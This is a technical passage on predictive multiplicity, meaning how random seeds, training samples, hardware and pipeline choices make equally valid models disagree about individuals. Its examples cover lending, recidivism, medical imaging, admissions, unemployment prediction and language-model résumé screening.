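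Jiang and colleagues call this pattern the Generalization Disagreement Equality. If it holds, a developer can estimate the models' error by counting how often they disagree on new cases, without knowing the right answers.

They prove that it does hold, on average over training runs, if the models' votes are calibrated. Take all the applicants for whom 70% of the networks predict repayment. The votes are calibrated if 70% of those applicants do repay, and if the votes match the outcomes in the same way at every other level of support. For 100 such applicants:

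- One network predicts repayment and another predicts default with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so two networks disagree about 42 people on average.
- The average network is wrong about 30% of the 70 who repay, which is 21 people, and about 70% of the 30 who default, which is another 21. That also makes 42.

If 90 of the 100 had repaid, the average network would have been wrong about only 34 of them, but the networks would still have disagreed about 42.

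The condition applies to votes across models, not to the probabilities from any one model. Suppose a lender has so much data that all its logistic regressions make the same decisions, and 20% of those decisions turn out wrong because of noise. The error is 20% and the disagreement is zero, though each model's probabilities may be excellent. Unanimous votes are calibrated only if the models are never wrong. The ten-applicant example fails the condition in the opposite direction. A, C and F each get two votes out of three for repayment, and all of them repay, so the votes understate how predictable these people are. Disagreement in that example is 40%, twice the error. A lender therefore has no reason to assume that the equality holds for its own models.

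Even for neural networks, the developer has to know that the votes are calibrated on the new cases. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that checking this requires the right answers for those cases, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues agree but think calibration may be a safe assumption when new cases resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal found that even on such data, calibration got worse as networks disagreed more, which is when an estimate of the error would be most valuable.

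The equality also holds only in total. Jiang and colleagues note that disagreement is greater than error for many individual cases and smaller for many others, and that these differences roughly cancel out. A lender therefore can't infer an applicant's chance of a wrong decision from how much the models disagree about her.

### Do more accurate models disagree less?

Black and colleagues argue that disagreement between models can grow as the models improve. They base this on dividing error into noise, bias and variance, and they measure variance as the probability that a model departs from the majority prediction for a person. Averaged over everyone, this variance equals the average conflict ratio. They prove that the expected disagreement between two models is always between half and twice this average.

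A straight dividing line may be too simple for the data, which gives it a high bias, but it moves little when the developer changes the seed or the sample. A flexible curve can follow the data more closely, but it bends differently in each training run, which gives it a higher variance. If switching from lines to curves removes more bias than it adds variance, the models become more accurate but disagree about more people.

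*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing argument that models with fewer errors should disagree less often, because two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong. The paper bases this on the Generalization Disagreement Equality. In its medical-imaging experiments, larger networks disagreed less when they were also more accurate, and disagreement changed little when they were not.

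The two arguments are compatible, because fewer errors lower the limit on disagreement without determining its actual level. Black and colleagues illustrate their case with a line that is about 75% accurate and a curve that is 92% accurate. Two such lines could disagree about as many as 50% of people, and two such curves about no more than 16%. But if the lines hardly move between training runs, they might actually disagree about 2% of people while the curves disagree about 10%. (The 2% and 10% are invented.)

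Lines like these also violate the calibration condition, since their votes are nearly unanimous but a quarter of their predictions are wrong. If the votes of both kinds of model were calibrated, disagreement would equal error for both, and the curves would have to disagree less. Black's argument therefore applies best when a developer moves from a simple, stable model class to a flexible one. Lockfisch and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments supporting it compared linear models with deep networks. Their own experiments compared networks of two sizes, both large, and researchers have found that disagreement roughly equals error in networks of that kind.

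How a developer gains accuracy also affects how much models disagree. More training data usually lowers variance, which reduces both error and disagreement. A more complex model class may lower bias but raise variance, so that error falls while disagreement rises.

Black and colleagues also put a number on how closely models must agree as they approach the lowest possible error. Let R be the lowest achievable error, and suppose that every applicant's true probability of repayment is more than k away from 50%. Then:

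expected disagreement ≤ (e − R) / k

Suppose a lender's models have an error of 17%, of which 15 points are unavoidable. If every applicant's probability is more than 20 points from 50%, two models can disagree about at most 0.02/0.2 = 10% of people on average, well under the general limit of 34%. If some applicants are only a little over five points away, the formula allows 40%, which is above the general limit and therefore no help. The formula is hard to apply in any case, because the lender doesn't know how much error is unavoidable or how close applicants' probabilities come to 50%. But the limit falls to zero when none of the models' error is avoidable, so noise alone doesn't make models disagree.

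*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that extra complexity can even remove disagreement under some kinds of training. The proofs cover models that predict a number, such as a risk score, and learn from independent samples. When training searches over all regression trees of a given depth, the average squared difference between two models' predictions shrinks towards zero as the permitted depth grows. A similar result holds for neural networks when training also searches over their architecture. This gives weaker assurance to lenders that turn scores into decisions, because two very similar scores can still fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

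## Experiments with random seeds and training samples

Accuracy limits how much models can disagree, but measuring their actual disagreement requires experiments. In work first posted in 2023, Cooper and colleagues held the pipeline fixed and used the bootstrap to imitate collecting new data. They set aside some of the COMPAS records for testing, drew 101 bootstrap samples from the rest, and trained a random forest on each sample to predict who would reoffend. They did this for ten train-test splits.

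About half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that two forests picked at random would disagree about any one of these people more than 30% of the time. For each of them, at least 19 of the 101 forests gave the minority prediction. For nearly a quarter of the test cases, self-consistency was close to 0.5, about the lowest possible value. The forests split almost evenly on these people, so a court that relied on a single forest would get a prediction determined largely by chance.

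These figures depend heavily on the model class. Cooper and colleagues ran the same test with other models and other datasets. The datasets included Taiwan Credit, which records defaults by credit-card customers, and Old Adult, which contains US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the share of test cases with a self-consistency below 0.75.

| Dataset and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Decision tree |
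|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white / white | 23% / 22% | 54% / 54% | 62% / 64% |
| Old Adult, women / men | 2% / 4% | 11% / 28% | 18% / 38% |
| Taiwan Credit, women / men | 2% / 3% | 24% / 28% | 57% / 60% |

On COMPAS, logistic regression had less than half as many unstable cases as the forests. It was also more accurate, with an error of about 33%, compared with 36–37% for the forests and 38–39% for the trees, and it had the lowest error on the other two datasets. The flexible models were less accurate and less stable here, whereas Black and colleagues had warned that such models may gain accuracy but lose stability. A developer could have avoided much of the arbitrariness by choosing logistic regression.

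### Differences between groups

Arbitrariness can also affect one group more than another. With random forests, most people in Old Adult had a self-consistency above 0.9, but men were more than twice as likely as women to fall below 0.75. The distance Cooper and colleagues computed between two groups' distributions of self-consistency was 0.127 for men and women in Old Adult and 0.007 for racial groups in COMPAS. In Old Adult, the forests misclassified 21% of the men and 9% of the women, so their predictions could disagree more for men. Differences in self-consistency this large were rare in the other datasets.

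Cooper and colleagues also make the broader claim that most of the standard datasets for fairness research look close to fair once variance is taken into account. They averaged each group's error rates over many models. They also built ensembles, which combine many models' votes, and had them withhold a prediction when the models disagreed too much. For logistic regression on COMPAS, they report a gap in false positives between white and non-white people of 2.1 percentage points for the average single model, and of 1.8 or 3.0 points for two versions of the ensemble. Earlier studies had often reported much larger gaps. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to testing only a few models, because each group's error rates varied widely between single models trained on the same task. They also found small gaps in much larger sets of mortgage records. They name Old Adult as one of two exceptions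 to the overall pattern.

The evidence from COMPAS is weaker than it looks. In their results, each group's false-positive and false-negative figures add up to its overall error rate, which happens only if both figures are shares of the whole group. A false-positive rate normally covers only the people who did not reoffend. Their results contain enough information to convert the figures for the average logistic regression:

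- **Non-white people:** the model flagged 45.3% as likely to reoffend, 14.7% wrongly, and missed another 18.3% who did reoffend. So 48.9% reoffended and 51.1% did not, and the usual false-positive rate is 14.7/51.1 = 28.8%.
- **White people:** the model flagged 30.8%, 12.6% wrongly, and missed 20.7%. So 38.9% reoffended and 61.1% did not, and the rate is 12.6/61.1 = 20.6%.

The gap is then about eight points instead of two, and the same conversion gives gaps of roughly seven and nine points for the ensembles. Cooper and colleagues are still right that fairness is poorly measured with only a few models, but on COMPAS a substantial gap remains after averaging over many models.

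### Changing only the starting weights

Lockfisch and colleagues (2025) kept the data fixed, unlike in bootstrapping, and changed only the random starting weights in a neural network's last layer. They took networks that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs, replaced the last layer with a random one, and then trained the whole network on medical images. They did this 50 times for each combination of dataset and network design, producing 1,500 networks in all.

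An image counted as unstable if the 50 networks did not all give it the same diagnosis. With one network design, 1.2% of blood-cell images were unstable, while with another, 50% of breast ultrasound images were. The networks classified about 99% of the blood cells correctly, so there were few errors on which their diagnoses could differ. The ultrasound task was harder, and its training set had only 546 images, compared with nearly 12,000 for blood cells.

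Lockfisch and colleagues used 500 of the networks to compare a design with 5.3 million adjustable weights to one with 19.5 million.

| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of stable images | Images that became stable or unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT scans | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points | 5.4% |
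| Eye scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points | 14.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points | 5.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points | 30.8% |

Stability clearly improved only for eye scans and breast ultrasound, where accuracy rose most. With chest X-rays, the share of stable images stayed almost the same, yet about one image in twenty switched between stable and unstable (last column). Some of this switching would probably occur even between two batches of 50 networks of the same size, because a single differing prediction is enough to make an image unstable.

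The networks did not always classify stable images correctly. On the X-rays in particular, all 50 networks sometimes made the same mistake, which retraining with new starting weights would not have revealed.

### Why one training sample is not enough

Lockfisch's networks all learned from the same images, and experiments by Frohnapfel and colleagues (2026) suggest that reusing one sample can hide a lot of conflict between models. In their coin-toss experiment, trees that differed in seed, depth and the rule for choosing questions still agreed too often when trained on a single sample, because they had all learned from the same tosses. When each tree got 8,000 fresh cases instead, the trees split about evenly on the coin-toss cases, as they should.

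The team then turned to census records from California, where the task was to predict whether a person had a job. They trained 253 trees in each of several ways:

- on one fixed sample of 7,000 people;
- on bootstrap samples of 2,800 or 4,200 people from that fixed sample;
- on the fixed sample with a little random noise in the features;
- on the fixed sample with one of the 13 features left out;
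- on 7,000 new people for every tree.

Training on the fixed sample revealed the fewest people with conflicting predictions and the fewest with a nearly even split. Leaving out a feature raised both numbers only slightly. Bootstrapping revealed more nearly even splits than fresh samples did, probably because the bootstrap samples were smaller and trees are less stable when trained on fewer cases. A developer with 7,000 records who bootstraps 2,800 of them may therefore overstate how much her model's predictions depend on chance.

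Bootstrapping also revealed more conflict than a fixed sample in nearly all of Frohnapfel's other tests, which covered five model classes and about a dozen datasets. The neural networks in these tests were small, however, and Jain and Bates found that the seed was the larger source of uncertainty in deep networks. Frohnapfel's results therefore do not show that the sample always matters more.

Researchers may not need many models to find most of the people who receive conflicting predictions. On a version of the COMPAS dataset, Frohnapfel and colleagues used an algorithm that lists every good small decision tree. It found more than two million, and for 52% of people, at least two of these trees gave conflicting predictions. With only 500 trees, trained in the ordinary way on varied data, the figure was 48%.

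### One person more or less

Removing one person's record from the training data can also change predictions about other people. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) measured how often this happens. They trained a small neural network on the same kind of census records as in Old Adult. The network predicted with 87% confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000. After they removed one man, a 39-year-old service worker with an 11th-grade education, and retrained the network, it made the opposite prediction about her. Removing him changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

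They also trained networks to decide whether two photographs show the same person, using about 13,000 pictures. They repeated the training 25 times, each time leaving out one randomly chosen individual, and controlled the starting weights and other sources of chance. Predictions changed in 12% of cases across training sets that differed by one image, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. For one pair of photographs of two different people, the network's confidence in a match fell from 0.84 to 0.07. In more systematic tests on several datasets, such changes affected up to 7% of the data.

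The service worker's record probably wasn't especially relevant to the woman's income, since the two people had little in common. A network learns in many small steps that each build on the last, so a slight change early in training can grow into a large one. Other slight changes might also have reversed the prediction for her.

*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) gives evidence that a single model's confidence is an imperfect guide to the stability of its predictions. The study tested two methods of finding cases whose predictions change when the model is retrained on a new bootstrap sample. One ranked cases by how unsure a single model was, and the other by how much two bootstrapped models differed. On all eight chemistry datasets, the top 10% of cases from the two-model method included more of the changes than the top 10% from the single-model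 method, by 1 to 13 percentage points.

### The order of the training cases

A random seed usually controls several things at once, including a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training cases. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested these two separately. They trained a small network on census records to predict income, 50 times varying both, 50 times varying only the starting weights and 50 times varying only the order. After each run they measured the gap between men's and women's error rates.

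The fairness gap varied as widely when only the order of the training data changed as when both the order and the starting weights changed. When the order stayed fixed, networks with different starting weights ended up with nearly the same gap. The gap also swung from one pass through the data to the next within a single run, because the most recently seen cases had the most influence. One more pass in a deliberately chosen order was enough to widen or narrow the gap with little effect on overall performance. A developer could use this to make a model fairer, or to make it look fair during a test.

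The experiment measured gaps between groups, and two networks with the same gap can still disagree about many individuals. Even so, it suggests that Lockfisch's figures leave out an important source of variation, because Lockfisch's networks differed only in their starting weights. A more recent paper, *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), counts individual cases. It reports that predictions for 6.2% of test items were right in some of twelve training runs and wrong in others, though the runs seem to have differed in the amount of training data as well as the seed.

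### Hardware

Even with every seed fixed, two training runs may give different models, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can vary between runs. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

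Developers train most neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide a calculation among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different types of GPU divide the work differently, so they add numbers in a different order. The resulting networks can have similar accuracy but very different predictions. Developers can make results repeatable on one type of GPU, but those controls do not carry over to another type.

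Without such controls, results can differ even on the same machine. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes an experiment with all other randomness removed. Repeated runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions, but on a GPU the networks' weights diverged within 100 training steps and the final predictions differed noticeably.

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, tried to measure how much of the variation in accuracy comes from the GPU. The standard deviation was 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds, so they concluded that the GPU accounts for nearly 74% of the variation. But when independent sources of variation combine, their variances add up, not their standard deviations. The GPU's share of the variance is therefore 0.02²/0.027², or about 55%.

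Hardware seems to matter much less after training. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept trained models fixed and changed only how the computer did the arithmetic. In one test, a language model classified 204,204 census, mortgage and hospital records. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, all its decisions on three GPUs matched the high-precision reference. A faster setting that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another, or about one in 5,000. The reported overlap implies that only about 22 people were affected on both GPUs, so for most of the others the outcome depended on which GPU was used.

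Heavier compression had a larger effect. When Zhang and Chu ran a bigger language model with 8-bit numbers, it classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. But that setting also rounds the model's weights, so it amounts to using a slightly different model.

### What the percentages depend on

The headline figures in these experiments use different thresholds for disagreement. Lockfisch's 50% includes every image on which at least one of 50 networks differed from the rest. Cooper's half of the people in COMPAS includes only those for whom at least 19 of 101 forests disagreed with the majority. Lockfisch's percentage would probably have been much lower under Cooper's rule.

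The share of unstable images also depends on how large a difference in accuracy is tolerated. Lockfisch and colleagues treated networks as equally good unless the confidence intervals around their accuracies were clearly apart. Those intervals were wide for breast ultrasound, which had only 156 test images. For the design with 50% unstable images, the best network had an error of 7.1%, and any network with an error below about 18% would have counted as equally good. For blood cells, with 3,421 test images, the same design had a best error of 0.7% and a limit of about 1.5%. Breast ultrasound, the dataset with the most conflict, therefore also had by far the loosest tolerance. A tighter one could have lowered its share of unstable images but not raised it.

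A stricter test compares two networks only on the images that exactly one of them gets right. For one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best one by this test. This comparison is somewhat too strict, because the best of 50 networks usually leads partly by luck on the test images.

Cooper and colleagues set no tolerance and kept every model the procedure produced. Their results show how much a person's prediction depends on chance in training, but not whether the models that disagreed about that person were equally accurate. *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* (2023) draws a similar distinction between conflict among near-best models and changes in predictions when a developer updates a model with new data. On real datasets, the two measured different things.

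More training data should make predictions steadier, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that predictions on many fairness benchmarks vary so much because the datasets have fewer than 25,000 records. Yet Black and Fredrikson found no consistent link between the size of a dataset and the effect of removing one person from it. Comparisons between datasets can hide such a link, because a larger dataset may also be harder to predict. The number of test cases matters too, because it limits how precisely a result can be measured. A figure of 50% from 156 images has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and there is further uncertainty about whether those images resemble a hospital's own patients.

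How researchers set the tolerance can reverse a comparison between datasets. Earlier studies found more multiplicity where the classes overlap more, for instance where borrowers who repay and those who default have similar files. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025), in *Data as a Lever*, found less multiplicity with more overlap when they compared slightly different versions of the same dataset and held all models to one fixed standard.

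Suppose the best model has an error of 15% on one version of a lender's data and 18% on a noisier version. If the lender accepts any model with an error of up to 20%, the limit is five points above the best error on the cleaner version but only two points above it on the noisier one, so fewer models qualify on the noisier version and their predictions can conflict less. If the lender instead accepts any model within two points of the best, the limits become 17% and 20%, and predictions will usually conflict more on the noisier version. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi prove their result only for versions that differ in a single record, and only when one of the two differing records is harder for all good models to classify. For larger differences they offer a conjecture, which their experiments support.

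## Experiments with features, data preparation and model class

A lender can give reasons for many of its modeling decisions, unlike its choice of random seed. For example, it can explain why it dropped a feature, changed how it fills in missing incomes or moved the decision threshold. Researchers measure the effect of such decisions by building a model many times with different options and comparing the results.

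The most systematic method is multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of options. Psychologists introduced it in 2016, after many published findings had failed to replicate, to see whether a result survived other reasonable ways of preparing the data. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to machine learning. A developer who follows their method will:

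1. list the decisions in the pipeline, including those that usually pass unnoticed, such as grouping ages into bands;
2. write down the plausible options for each decision;
3. build a pipeline, or "universe", for every combination of options;
4. train and test a model in each universe, recording its accuracy and any other result of interest, such as a gap between groups;
5. work out which decisions account for the differences in the results.

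The results cover only the decisions on the list, which can include options that are plausible but not good. Simson and colleagues advise against dropping small racial groups from the training data, but they included it as an option because developers do it.

### Dividing the variation among decisions

For the last step, Simson and colleagues used functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which divides the variation in a result among the decisions and their combinations. In an invented example, a lender varies whether the model uses postcodes and whether the approval threshold is lenient or strict. These two decisions give four universes, and in each one the lender measures the gap between two groups' error rates, in percentage points.

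| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without postcodes | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| With postcodes | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| Average | 4 | 10 | 7 |

- **Postcodes:** the averages of 3 and 11 are each 4 points from the overall average of 7, which contributes 4² = 16 to the variance.
- **Threshold:** the averages of 4 and 10 are each 3 points from 7, which contributes 3² = 9.
- **Interaction:** if the two effects simply added up, postcodes with a strict threshold would give a gap of 7 + 4 + 3 = 14. The actual gap is 16. Each of the other universes also misses its sum by 2 points, which contributes 2² = 4.

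The total variance is 29, so postcodes account for 55% of it, the threshold for 31% and the interaction for 14%. Postcodes widen the gap by 4 points under the lenient threshold and by 12 under the strict one. A lender that tested postcodes only under the lenient threshold would have badly underestimated their effect under the strict one.

These shares don't measure the size of the variation. Postcodes would still account for 55% if every gap in the table were a hundredth as large. Like the earlier split between pipelines and chance, the shares depend on which options the lender compares.

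### 61,440 ways to predict health coverage

Simson and colleagues tried the method on US census records of people under 65 who earned less than $30,000 a year. The task was to predict who had public health insurance. They varied nine decisions:

- whether to leave out race, sex or both as features;
- which racial groups, if any, to drop from the training data;
- whether to rescale the numerical features;
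- whether and how to group ages into bands;
- whether and how to group incomes into bands;
- how to turn ordered categories into numbers;
- which of four model classes to use;
- whether to split the records into training and test data purely at random, or to "stratify" the split so that both parts have the same mix of outcomes, racial groups or both;
- whether to use a threshold of 0.5, or to classify only the lowest-scoring 10% or 25% of people as uninsured.

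The combinations came to 61,440 universes. In each one, the team calculated two rates for every racial group: the share of insured people whom the model classified correctly, and the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly classified as insured. They found the largest gap between any two groups on each rate, and used the larger of those two gaps as their fairness metric. The metric is 0 if the rates are the same for every group and 1 if the groups differ as much as possible.

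The metric ranged from 0 to 1. The method of splitting the data accounted for 37.5% of the variation, its interaction with the threshold for 31.3%, and the threshold alone for 8.1%. Each of the other 508 effects accounted for less than 1%. Neither leaving out race or sex nor the choice of model class was among the ten largest effects on its own. Because of the interaction between split and threshold, classifying only the lowest 10% as uninsured gave the least fair models when the split was stratified by outcome, but the fairest on average under every other kind of split.

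This technical detail of the split had a surprisingly large effect, some of which may come from the test rather than the models. The split also determines who is in the test data, and the smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the records. An error rate calculated from a handful of people can jump from 0 to 1 when one or two of them move into or out of the test data, and the metric is based on the most extreme gap. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five other seeds and got very similar rankings, so the result was not due to one particular split. But the repeats can't distinguish a change in the models from a change in how well the test measured them.

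Accuracy also varied across the universes, from 42% to 72%, and fell into three clusters, largely according to the threshold. The 61,440 models therefore do not form a Rashomon set under any ordinary tolerance, and some of the variation in fairness comes from comparing good models with bad ones. But most universes had similar F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) and still differed widely in fairness, so differences in performance do not explain all of the variation.

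The team then kept each model fixed and varied only the fairness test. They tried 28 combinations of choices, such as whether to compare white people with everyone else combined or to compare every group separately, and whether to test on the whole dataset or only on Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the metric varied by at least 0.9 across these tests, although no one's prediction changed. A large change in a group-level metric is therefore no evidence that individuals would have been treated differently.

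Few developers can train tens of thousands of models, but a small sample may be enough. When Simson and colleagues ran the functional ANOVA on random samples of about 600 universes, 1% of the total, the estimated shares had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The small samples were much less reliable for ranking the minor decisions.

### Predicting unemployment in Germany

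Employment agencies in several countries have tried models that predict which newly unemployed people will still be out of work a year later. The prediction can determine how much help a person gets. In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) built 900 pipelines for this task from German social-security records. They varied the number of training records (1,000, 5,000 or 25,000), the years those records came from, the features, whether they dropped non-Germans from the training data, whether they rescaled the features, and the model class.

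Their question was how sure the models were, and whether they were equally reliable for different groups. They measured this with conformal prediction, which gives each person a list of plausible outcomes instead of a single one. To get lists that are right 90% of the time, the developer:

1. trains a model and applies it to a separate set of past cases, called the calibration data;
2. notes the probability that the model gave to what actually happened in each case;
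3. finds the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach;
4. lists, for each new person, every outcome whose probability reaches the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 35%. A job seeker with an 80% chance of finding work within a year gets a list with only that outcome, because the other outcome's probability of 20% is below the cut-off. One whose chances are 55% and 45% gets both outcomes, and the agency might pass her file to a caseworker. If new cases resemble the calibration data, about 90% of all lists will contain the true outcome, a share called coverage. The method guarantees this coverage for people overall but not for any particular group.

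With two possible outcomes, the average list had between 1.11 and 1.33 entries, depending on the pipeline. Every list had one or two entries, so the share of people whose list contained both outcomes ranged from 11% to 33%. Broden and colleagues also ran the analysis with a target that had three outcomes: under six months without work, six to twelve months, and longer. The average list then had between 1.90 and 2.27 entries. The table shows how much of the variation in list length each main effect explained.

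| Decision | Two outcomes | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | 30.8% | 19.8% |
| Rescaling the features | 19.2% | 16.5% |
| Number of training records | 18.0% | 35.7% |
| Model class with rescaling | 16.7% | 10.9% |

Rescaling keeps values in the same order, so it should hardly affect tree-based models, but it can change a linear model that penalises large weights. This difference probably explains the interaction in the last row. The ranking changed little when the team repeated the analysis with five other seeds, but changing the target moved the number of training records from third place to first.

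In the median pipeline, the lists included the true outcome close to 91% of the time for job seekers overall, for women and for non-Germans. Among non-Germans, however, this coverage was 92.7% for men and 88.6% for women. An audit that checked gender and nationality separately would have missed this gap.

Models built from many trees gave the shortest lists, but they also lowered coverage for non-German women by about two percentage points compared with logistic regression. An agency that chose the model with the shortest lists would have made its predictions less reliable for this group. Training on 25,000 records instead of 1,000 shortened the lists by as much as switching to trees did, with almost no effect on non-German women's coverage. Dropping all non-Germans from the training data also left that coverage nearly unchanged. These estimates come from a simplified calculation that ignores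 interactions and explains 62% of the variation in the group's coverage.

The rankings from the two multiverse analyses can't be merged. Rescaling mattered a lot in the German study and very little in the American study, but the German study measured the length of lists and the American study measured a gap in error rates. The German study also had no threshold to vary, and it split the data by year. Both studies analyzed groups, so they do not show whether a given job seeker or patient would have received a different prediction.

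### Leaving out race

The most disputed feature choice is probably whether to use race. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports a simulation in which a college admits students by their predicted grades, using data on a representative sample of American teenagers. The comparison held one measure of performance fixed, so that in every case 14% of those admitted went on to have a grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 19% of those admitted when the model used race and 7% when it did not. The model that used race correctly placed in the safest tenth some students whom the race-blind model put among the riskiest fifth.

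Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, measured how removing features affects individuals, using nearly 60,000 real applications to a selective engineering-focused university. The university used a model's scores to decide which applications to read first. They trained a similar model on three years of past decisions and used it to rank the following year's 15,540 applicants. They then removed the 12 features that described race and ethnicity, as the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions required.

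The two models performed about equally well. The university had admitted or waitlisted 47% of the applicants ranked in the top 20% by the original model, and 49% of those ranked there by the model without race. But removing race reduced the share of underrepresented minorities in the top group from 53% to 20%. Since these minorities made up 16% of all applicants, the figures imply that an underrepresented applicant's chance of reaching the top group fell from about 65% to 25%, while everyone else's rose from about 11% to 19%. Leaving out the applicant's intended major instead of race barely changed the make-up of the group.

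Lee and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of each model on bootstrap samples to test whether each applicant's result was consistent. They counted a result as consistent if at least 97.5% of the versions agreed on whether the applicant belonged in the top group.

| Applicants | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top group | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
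| Not consistent | 31% | 42% |

The top group has room for 20% of applicants. With race in the model, 9% of applicants were sure of a place, so more than half of the places went to people whom another sample might have left out. Without race, that share rose to about three quarters. One likely reason is that the university had considered race in the decisions used to train the model, so removing it probably left more applicants near the cut-off.

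Stability isn't always good for the applicant. In *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, an earlier version of the study with more detail on individuals, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) report that removing race from the models made results less stable for white, Asian, Hispanic and multiracial applicants. Results became slightly more stable for Black applicants, because the models without race more consistently left them out of the top group.

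Removing a sensitive feature can also have little effect. In the German unemployment study, the choice of which personal features to leave out (nationality, sex, both, age or none) explained less than 1% of the variation in the length of the lists. That model was trained to predict how long people stayed out of work, rather than how officials had treated them, as in the admissions model.

### Targets, missing values and filtering

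Changing the target can change what a person is eligible for even if nothing else changes. Someone who will be out of work for eight months is a medium-risk case under Broden's three-outcome target but not a long-term case under the two-outcome one. An Austrian system with similar categories reportedly gave priority to the medium group. Black and colleagues' definition of model multiplicity takes the target as given, so it excludes comparisons between targets.

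After choosing a target, a developer has to decide how to handle missing data. An applicant who left her income blank might be given the average income, or the income of the most similar applicant. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi treat datasets that differ only in how missing values were filled in as neighbours, since most of their records are identical. In an income prediction task, the share of people who received conflicting predictions from good models ranged from 14% to 24%, depending only on how the team filled in the missing values.

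This affects at least 10% of the population, although the paper describes it as up to 10%. If 14% of people receive conflicting predictions under one method and 24% under another, at least 10% must change status, and 38% would if the two groups did not overlap. The team designed these methods to raise or lower the amount of conflict, so a developer who switches between two standard methods may see a smaller change. The methods could change the amount of conflict more when more values were missing.

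Developers also balance data, for instance by copying defaulters' records until they are as common as those of borrowers who repaid. Balancing tends to raise every applicant's predicted risk, because the model learns from data in which default is more common than in reality. A lender that balances its data but keeps its old threshold will therefore refuse more people. Much of the difference between its decisions before and after balancing will be due to this stricter policy. The lender would have to reset the threshold to see what balancing itself had changed.

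Filtering means leaving out some records. The multiverse studies found only small average effects from dropping racial groups or non-Germans from the training data. Those averages cover everybody or a whole group, so they could hide larger changes for a few people.

### Language models as screeners and moderators

An employer can now have a general-purpose language model judge résumés without training a model of its own. The employer still has to choose the model, write the instructions (the prompt) and decide what form the answer should take.

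The choice of model can change many individual predictions. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models judged the same résumés and did not all reach the same verdict on 39% of them. If only two verdicts were possible, any two of the models would have disagreed on 26% of the résumés on average, because a two-to-one split means that two of the three pairs disagree. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in leniency. GPT-5.1 gave the highest average marks for content, structure and language, and an employer could correct for that by setting a higher pass mark for that model. The study used the models' own verdicts as the correct answers, so it can't show whether the models were equally accurate.

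The form in which a model is asked to answer can also change its judgment. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job, asking for judgments in six ways, including a pass or fail, a numerical score, and a choice between two candidates. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail did, which gives an employer a reason to prefer them. When the models compared two candidates, their choice depended significantly on which résumé came first. That order is as arbitrary as a random seed, because nobody has a reason to put one candidate first. Varying the candidates' names to suggest different races, ethnicities and castes had little or no effect.

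Most evidence on prompt wording concerns averages. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning lowered one of the study's two validity scores by 0.06 on average and raised the other by 0.07. Neither wording was better on both scores, so an employer could defend either. These averages do not measure how many candidates would have got a different result.

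*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tracks decisions on individual posts. In the study, two language models were asked to flag posts that broke a platform's rules, using increasingly detailed versions of the rules. One model made the same decision at every level of detail for 95% of randomly chosen posts, and the other did so for 96%. This is reassuring, but most random posts are probably harmless under any version of the rules, so the remaining 4–5% could be a large share of the posts that were ever flagged. The people who wrote those posts are the ones with reason to care about the wording.

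Candidates can also change the outcome by presenting the same facts differently. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote several versions of each résumé that differed in wording, layout and polish but contained the same evidence of competence. They then had language models compare pairs of candidates. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that was best at identifying the stronger candidate, reversed 29.6% of its decisions when the presentation changed, and Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Both are small models from 2024, far weaker than those an employer could use now. The model stayed the same in each comparison, so these reversals are not model multiplicity. But some versions imitated errors in extracting text from a document, and the employer chooses the extraction software.

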